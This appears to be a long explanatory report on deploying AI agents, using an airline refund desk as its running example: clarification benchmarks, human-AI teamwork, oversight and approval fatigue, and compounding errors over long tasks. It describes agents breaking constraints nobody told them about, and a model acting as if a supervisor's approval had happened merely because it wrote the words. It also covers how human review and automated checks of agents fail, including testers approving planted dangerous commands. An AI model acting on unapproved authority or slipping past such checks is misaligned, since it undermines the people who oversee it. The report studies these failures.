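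Watching for rare failures is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, someone monitoring it can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

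At a refund desk, the agent would handle the simple cancellations and pass the disputes to a clerk. Earlier clerks learned the rules by processing ordinary refunds, but a clerk hired after the change would face disputes without that practice. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. A refund clerk has one advantage over a plant operator, since most refunds can wait while she reads the file.

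### Asking before acting

Suppose a customer writes, "My husband is ill and can't fly on Friday. Please refund the ticket." The booking is for two people. She may want to cancel the whole trip, or cancel only his seat and travel alone.

Decision theory gives a rule for when to ask. If U(a) is the value of action a, a question is worth asking when

E[value of the best action after the answer] − maxₐ E[U(a)] > cost of asking.

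The first term averages over the answers the customer might give. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants to cancel the whole trip, a wrong guess costs $300 to fix, and answering a question takes $2 worth of her time. Acting on the more likely reading has an expected cost of 0.3 × $300 = $90, which is more than the $2 for asking, so the agent should ask.

The same rule excludes many questions. Asking which card should receive the refund is pointless, because the rulebook requires refunds to go to the original payment method whatever she answers. Asking whether she bought insurance is unnecessary, because the booking record shows this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this principle by having the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

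The customer can't resolve every ambiguity. The rulebook accepts illness as a reason for cancelling, but it may be unclear whether the husband's illness also lets his wife cancel her ticket. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on simulated retail returns whose outcome depends on how the agent reads an ambiguous policy. Its tasks contain almost three ambiguities on average, and human annotators disagreed substantially about them. An agent should take such questions to a supervisor, who can decide what the airline wants.

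### How well agents ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice what they don't know. They took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave useful answers only to questions that addressed one of the gaps.

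The database tasks tested models from early 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

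On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask.

The drops are so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking. The last two columns are a better measure of judgment. The GPT models rarely asked questions, while Gemini asked more, but its questions were often irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps resolved, R, and the share of relevant questions, P, into a score called Ask-F1, equal to 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

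An agent can't ask all its questions at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The refund agent likewise has to open the booking to see that there are two passengers.

Asking late also hurts performance. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not they had asked for it. On one set of tasks with unclear goals, agents solved 40% without clarification and 80% with full instructions, again counting the best of three runs. They solved 78% when clarification came 10% of the way through the run, but only 50% when it came at 30%, and by 70% it no longer helped. When the missing information was about input data, clarification still helped somewhat until about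 halfway through, probably because agents could find some of the data themselves. These results come from small samples, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was unclear, the questions came too late to recover most of the loss. For example, learning that the customer wanted to travel alone helps little once the refund agent has cancelled both seats.

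Asking for clarification helps least when the instructions omit or blur a constraint. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 computer tasks, and ran them with 20 combinations of model and scaffold. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. They then estimated the effect of answering the agent's questions by replacing each run in which it asked with its results under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have helped agents complete unfinished tasks, but most of the constraint violations would have remained.

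A likely reason is that an agent can't proceed without a goal, but it can proceed without noticing that a rule is missing. An agent that hasn't been told about the insurance requirement will refund an uninsured customer. The airline should therefore put such rules in the rulebook or in a shield, rather than rely on the agent to ask about them.

Prompting doesn't seem to be enough to teach models good judgment about asking questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions. They instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed reference model assigned to the correct answer. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for a high Ask-F1 score. Its questions and success rate improved, and training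 on one kind of task helped with the other. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. For about 84% of all instructions, clear and vague, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary.

Excess questions waste users' effort and fill the model's input with irrelevant material, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks. Even useful answers may not fully make up for an unclear request. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), every model that could question the user still did significantly worse than the same model given complete instructions from the start.

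### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, compare human-AI teams with people alone and with either people or AI alone, whichever performs better. They express each difference as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If a team beats people alone, AI has helped them, but combining the two was worthwhile only if the team beats the better of them alone.

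The same researchers had published a first analysis in 2024, based on 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises that analysis, notes that teams showed losses when making decisions but gains when creating content. Teams outperformed both people and AI when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, so one might have expected newer systems to work better with people.

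The new analysis does not support that. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers behind the analysis checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern.

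Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments may explain this. At the refund desk, a supervisor might decide whether one passenger's illness covers both tickets, while the agent finds the booking and calculates the amount. This seems more promising than having a clerk review every calculation by an agent that is better at calculating. But the results vary so widely between experiments that an airline would need to test its own clerks and agent, separately and together.

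*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which agents and simulated people worked on data analysis. Adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when teams had both a shared memory and a rule that a designated participant must approve certain actions. Simulated people don't get bored or distracted, so the experiment tests how a team is organised but not how carefully real people would check.

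### How companies keep people involved

Companies that use agents have mostly given them little autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepared insurance approvals always looked up the coverage, reviewed medical necessity and identified risks, in that order.

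Pan and colleagues found that people often make the final check, as when an agent suggests a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out. Most of the agents served a company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before they reached a customer. The researchers think people may stay involved by design, not only as a temporary measure. Their respondents came largely from their own professional networks, and agents have improved since 2025, so the exact percentages may not describe companies today.

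Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. At the time, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

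The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also leave room for doubt, since the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption rate shows that users were present, but it doesn't measure how many serious mistakes they missed.

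The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across Anthropic's wider business, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' software did.

### The case against full autonomy

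In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that people should always keep some control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. The refund agent is at the fourth level, because it chooses its own steps but can use only the tools the airline gives it.

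Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some involve a trade-off. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can do more for its user but may also displace workers. For safety, privacy and security, they found that the risk grows with each transfer of control to the agent. Errors can compound, an agent with access to more systems can do more damage, and an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. People may also trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong. Because the researchers found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, they conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

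Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control, in reply to those who want it to be fully autonomous because it might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

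The argument is persuasive about the direction of the risk, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is at each level or how much human control reduces it. The boundary is also hard to apply because programming agents now routinely write and run code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how tightly their environment restricts them. The missile alarm was a rare event that had everyone's attention, unlike the hundredth request a person approves in an afternoon.

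### When approval becomes routine

Critics object that people stop reading what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test this, the company had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

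An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and the testers were not risking their own code. Even so, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from Bainbridge's account of vigilance, and it is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

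People also can't keep up when they have to approve large numbers of decisions. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, checking a day's requests takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Clerks under pressure to go faster would presumably catch less.

Defenders of human control reply that it doesn't require approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say no when a system departs from their goals. Reliable overrides and clear limits on what the system may do can make this possible. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. When Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them, though some rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns. Anthropic now lets the automated check handle routine actions by default but still advises people to review high-stakes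 changes themselves.

An airline could similarly let software enforce the payment rules and have clerks read only unusual or expensive cases. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a similar process, in which a second model scores its confidence in each answer and experts review the answers with low scores. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, and researchers have tried to provide statistical guarantees for this kind of referral to a person. The same teams send experts a random sample of the high-scoring answers. At a refund desk, such a sample could reveal errors that received high scores and would give clerks regular practice with ordinary refunds.

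## Whether the risk of failure builds up with every step

A clerk who can check only part of an agent's work needs to know which steps are most likely to go wrong. If every step is equally risky, she can check at random. If one mistake leads to the next, she should concentrate on the later steps, and if agents mostly fail at the start, on the first few. The formula pᴴ assumes equal risk at every step. Agents fail more often on longer tasks in most tests, but that doesn't show that each step adds the same risk. Researchers have not settled whether the risk rises or falls as a single task goes on. For some tasks, correcting each step before the next begins can keep the total risk very small.

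### Unfamiliar states

The mathematical argument that mistakes lead to more mistakes is older than language-model agents. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert reaches, the number of mistakes over T steps grows with εT² in the worst case, rather than being about εT, as one might expect.

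The reason is that the demonstrations contain only states the expert reached. For example, recordings of a good driver rarely show a car with two wheels on the grass. When the learner makes its first mistake, it may reach a state the demonstrations don't cover. It has no examples of what to do there, so it may keep making mistakes until the end of the task. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

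A first mistake at step 1 can spoil all T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. Since the chance of a first mistake at any particular step is at most ε, the expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, this limit is about 2 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the learner always recovered at once. Doubling the length to 40 steps almost quadruples the limit, to about 8 mistakes, while the figure with immediate recovery doubles to 0.4.

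This result is about the total harm from mistakes, whereas pᴴ is the chance of making none. The difference doesn't matter on a pass-or-fail test, because the first mistake already fails the task. It does matter when an agent processing a long list of refunds misreads one column and gets every later refund wrong. Many customers lose money, but a pass-or-fail score records only one failure.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

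Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training examples in the states the learner reaches. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking some turns, and the expert notes what it would have done in every state. The developer adds these notes to the earlier examples, retrains the learner on all of them and repeats the cycle.

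The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate on the states visited during training. The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. For example, a refund agent that opens the wrong booking can recover with one more look-up, but if it wrongly cancels a trip and the seats are sold, even an expert can't restore them.

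*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found the same mismatch, covariate shift, in language-model agents. It represented agents' trajectories as points in a numerical space and found that the shift got worse as a run went on. Its remedy is to have the student model begin a task and an expert model finish it.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) alternated at random between student and teacher, giving the teacher fewer turns as training progressed. The teacher supplied the preferred action at every turn, whoever was acting. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% and the one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points better than the next best training method. That method also trained students on states they had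 reached themselves, so the gain doesn't measure how much unfamiliar states had been hurting their performance.

Cloning may also be less fragile than the classic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the −Σ ln π that developers minimise when they train language models on demonstrations. This loss limits the learner's error over a whole demonstration instead of at each step separately. With a deterministic expert and one policy for all steps, the regret (the reward lost by comparison with the expert) is at most proportional to

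R × ln|Π| / n,

where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from and n is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the regret grows linearly instead of quadratically. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this.

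Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, and regret did not grow with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the agent can copy the expert exactly. This assumption fails if the expert knows something the agent can't see, as when GPT-2 learned household chores from a planning program that had extra information. Foster and colleagues also expect cloning to be unstable in practice for reasons their theory doesn't capture. The theory therefore identifies a way for errors to multiply, but an airline can't use it to determine whether its own agent's errors do.

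### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's measurements and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a person would need for the task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. This is the formula pᴴ with minutes in place of steps. If so, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

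Under a constant hazard, as under pᴴ, the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. METR's early figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit much worse. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

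People did not fit the constant-hazard hypothesis either. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is too high.) People succeeded at more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combined people of different ability.

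By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports his conclusion that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their hazard rates fall as a task goes on. A month earlier, Fergus Hamilton had fitted curves that allow the hazard to change. He too found that it fell for the best models, and that it fell even more steeply for people.

The difference is large for a business that needs high reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the hazard is constant, its 99% horizon is about 4 minutes. Extending METR's type of curve through the 50% and 80% figures instead gives about 7 seconds. Neither number is a measurement, but the gap between them shows how little we can infer from the 50% horizon about work that has to succeed nearly every time.

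### How a mixture of tasks can mislead

Zhao argues that horizon curves can't show whether the hazard falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a point Ord had noted in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

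| Kind of task | One-hour tasks completed | Two-hour tasks completed | One-hour tasks completed twice in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Hard | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Average | 58.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

Calculated from the averages for single runs alone, the agent's chance of failing is 42% in the first hour and, if it survives, 23% in the second. The hazard seems to fall by almost half because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by the second hour, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy.

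Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type whose slope, b, is 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. This condition holds for every model whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio is about one eleventh, so the figures that seemed to refute the half-life model are compatible with it, but they are equally compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

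### What a second run adds

The last two columns of the table are identical because, when the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two short runs will both succeed more often than one long run will. If the hazard falls, two short runs will both succeed less often than one long run.

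Let S(t) be the share of runs that succeed on tasks of length t. In Zhao's model,

P(two runs of the same task both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The number k is 1 if the hazard stays constant during a task, more than 1 if it rises and less than 1 if it falls. The left side is pass^2, which can be estimated from repeated runs. If k is 2, for example, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of about 1 hour 25 minutes.

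Zhao applied this to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard. In the older release, the 95% confidence intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks. But when he separated the tasks that METR had timed with people from those whose times it had estimated, neither group gave a clear result for any model.

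The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault spoiled a whole batch of runs, they would fail together, which would look like evidence of a rising hazard. For the older data, Zhao relied on pairs of runs from different batches, though those runs could still share other causes of failure. The method also assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty, and that METR's type of curve fits. The data can't confirm these assumptions. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though he checked the proofs and results.

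The value of k is also hard to interpret because METR never gives an agent the first half of a task and then the whole of it, so its one-hour and two-hour tasks are different tasks. A k above 1 may mean that mistakes build up during a run, or that an agent finds a task more than twice as hard when a person needs twice as long. Agreement between runs also raises k, and runs agree when a model always solves some tasks and always fails others, as GPT-5 often did near its horizon. An agent that fails at the same obstacle every time would produce this agreement even if its mistakes did not build up.

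The reanalysis shows that Ord's later conclusion, that the hazard falls during a task, doesn't follow from the horizon curves. The evidence for a rising hazard is less convincing because it depends on assumptions that nobody has tested.

### Longer tasks and more steps

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, deliberately varied task length across 396 tasks they wrote in software, web research and document processing. They ran ten openly available models three times on each task. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks. About two-thirds of the decline came between the two shortest categories, and success did not fall further beyond two hours.

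The kind of work affected scores more than the time a task takes a person. When the researchers gave credit for partly finished tasks, the average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because an agent takes in each document with a single call. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. These results support the idea that risk grows with the number of steps the agent takes, and they are a reason to doubt hazard rates measured in human minutes.

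Khanal and colleagues claim that reliability falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict. They assume in their examples that each length category contains twice as many steps as the one before. On that assumption, the reliability of some weaker models does fall faster at first. But if the doubling continues to the longest tasks, all ten models did better on those tasks than a constant risk predicts. The researchers also report that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on short tasks ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on the longest tasks. They attribute this increase to errors that persist from step to step, but long tasks may just be harder from the beginning.

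*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tracked the risk step by step in a much simpler task, modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one at the end. Agents took the small reward at the start in 6.2% of the 84,540 runs and at any point in 17.6%, which works out at about 0.7% for each later step. The risk per step seems to drop sharply after the start, but the total combines eight models, most of them small or old, under 64 conditions. The combinations of model and condition most likely to give in may have done so first, just as hard tasks fail first in METR's data.

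### Leaving the usual path

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes this problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) makes this comparison using Toolathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, then measured how closely each run's tools matched this list. At a refund desk, the list might contain the tools for finding the customer, opening the booking and cancelling it.

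Successful runs matched the list slightly better than failed runs, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was not significant in the first half of a run. It became significant about three-quarters of the way through and was clearest at the end. After an agent called a tool outside the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list too. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift off course and that each departure makes another more likely.

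The late difference does not fit well with the idea that one early mistake decides the outcome. The evidence that departures cause further departures is weaker. A run may need an unusual tool several times in a row, which would produce the same pattern without any harm. Unusual calls also clustered in successful runs, where the increase was 20.7 points, compared with 24.7 in failed ones. In about 40% of the combinations, the successful runs did not match the list better than the failed ones.

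Drift also explains only a limited share of the failures. In 65% of the combinations with three runs, the model failed all three. Only about 15% of all failed runs came from combinations in which the model also succeeded at least once. For the rest, there is no sign that the model could do the task. Lee estimates that if the one-third of runs that match the list least were restarted at the three-quarter point, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, but he hasn't tried it. A restart would also have to come before any action that can't be undone.

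### A chain of 196 calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) built a task in which every step depends on the one before. The agent makes 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model must copy four large numbers from one call to the next without changing a digit. A single wrong digit almost certainly makes the final result wrong.

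On one provider's servers, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62%. Under the formula, that rate requires a step accuracy of about 99.75%. The 62% excludes another 71 runs that produced no fingerprint. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 20%, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

A constant risk of failure at each step does not describe how these runs failed. Nearly half of the runs without a result stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the procedure's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did. A simple program could detect when an agent has skipped those rounds.

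Results also depended heavily on what the scaffold kept in the model's input. When the scaffold removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing this reasoning might protect thinking models from their own mistakes. The difference is probably due to the tasks, because their running-sum task required only the last total, whereas the MD5 agent seems to use its reasoning as working memory.

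### A million steps without an error

If mistakes at one step spoil the next, a developer can try to remove them before it begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

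Their system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call to a language model receives only what it needs for one move, and returns the move and the new position. Because the input doesn't include a long history, it contains no old mistakes for the model to copy. The system also makes several independent calls for the same move and counts their answers as votes, stopping when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning also went wrong.

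Suppose each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, using a single call per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. With a required lead of three votes, the error rate is about one in a million moves, so a run solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it does so about 99% of the time. The risk still builds up with every move, but each extra vote in the required lead makes the error rate per move 99 times smaller.

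This requires few calls when each call is accurate. In a race of this kind, the average number of calls per move is about k/(2p − 1). For p = 0.99 and a lead of four, that is 4.1 calls per move, or about 4.3 million for the puzzle. If p were 0.6, the same overall success rate would require a lead of 46 votes and about 230 calls per move. Splitting the task into small steps keeps p high. A call that had to produce 100 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

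Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the full puzzle without error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve it too, but they chose it to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks. The result shows that a risk of error at each step doesn't make long tasks impossible. It is less informative about agents that must plan, because the researchers defined the steps in advance. They describe automatically finding a good way to divide a task into steps as an open problem.

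### Which tasks allow this kind of correction

Voting works when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If 60% of calls misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, 40% read it correctly, and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the correct reading wins only 16% of the time. Voting then makes the agent more consistent but also wrong more often. Voting also wouldn't correct an error like the skipped rounds in MD5 if every copy of the model made it. When Pai and Xian had a second model do the arithmetic, taking the majority of three answers removed most of the second model's errors, but the first model still lost track of the four numbers.

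The developer must also be able to repeat a step without affecting the world, compare the answers and fit everything the next step needs into a short summary. Some of a refund agent's work meets these conditions. Before any money moves, the airline could have five copies of the model vote on whether an economy passenger with insurance and an illness qualifies, and how much she should get back. Even a few hundred extra calls might cost less than a wrongly cancelled trip. But the agent can't ask the customer the same question five times, and a model given only the latest message may miss what she said at the beginning. Voting also can't reverse an action the agent has already taken.

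### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell whether the risk of failure grows with each step or longer tasks are just harder. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on a whole task and on its opening parts, and deliberately introducing errors during the runs. Lee proposes copying runs partway through, then letting one copy continue unchanged while steering another back towards the usual path.

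An airline could combine these ideas by testing the agent on 40 bookings disrupted by a storm, which it must process in one run. The airline would repeat the test many times with the first 5, 10, 20 or all 40 bookings, and shuffle the order so that later bookings are no harder than earlier ones. A higher error rate on the thirtieth booking than on the third would show that the risk rises within a run. Halfway through each run, the airline would make three copies. One would continue with its own record, one with a mistake planted in the record, and one with a fresh model given only a correct summary of the work so far.

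If the fresh copy makes fewer mistakes than the one that continues, the airline should split large batches into short runs. If only the planted mistake raises the error rate, the airline should check each booking before the agent moves on to the next. If all three copies do equally well, and no worse than at the start, the risk is the same for every booking, and the clerk can check bookings at random.

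## Whether a model trained to predict text chooses actions well

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still choose the wrong steps. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote next, and an accurate prediction isn't always a good decision. A model trained this way may treat its own guesses as an expert's informed choices. It may also settle on the first option that works without checking whether another is better. Developers now add reinforcement learning after pretraining, which should help with both problems. In 2026 tests, the strongest models could explore an unfamiliar environment well, but not reliably, and smaller models still failed on very simple problems.

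### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Suppose an airline's clerks waive a cancellation fee only after a supervisor approves the waiver by phone. The transcripts contain the sentence "I've waived the fee" but not the phone call. A model trained on them learns, correctly, that a supervisor has approved the waiver whenever a clerk writes this sentence. If the model writes the sentence itself, it may continue as if a supervisor had approved the waiver, even though none has.

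*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses this error using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert was told. The model can then predict the expert's results perfectly, because if the expert chooses box 1, the prize must be in box 1.

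Now the model has to choose a box itself. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1 before looking inside. But a random choice gives no information about where the prize is, so the correct probability is still 0.5.

Let θ be the box that holds the prize, a the chosen box and o what turns out to be inside. The mistaken update is

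P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

and the correct one is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

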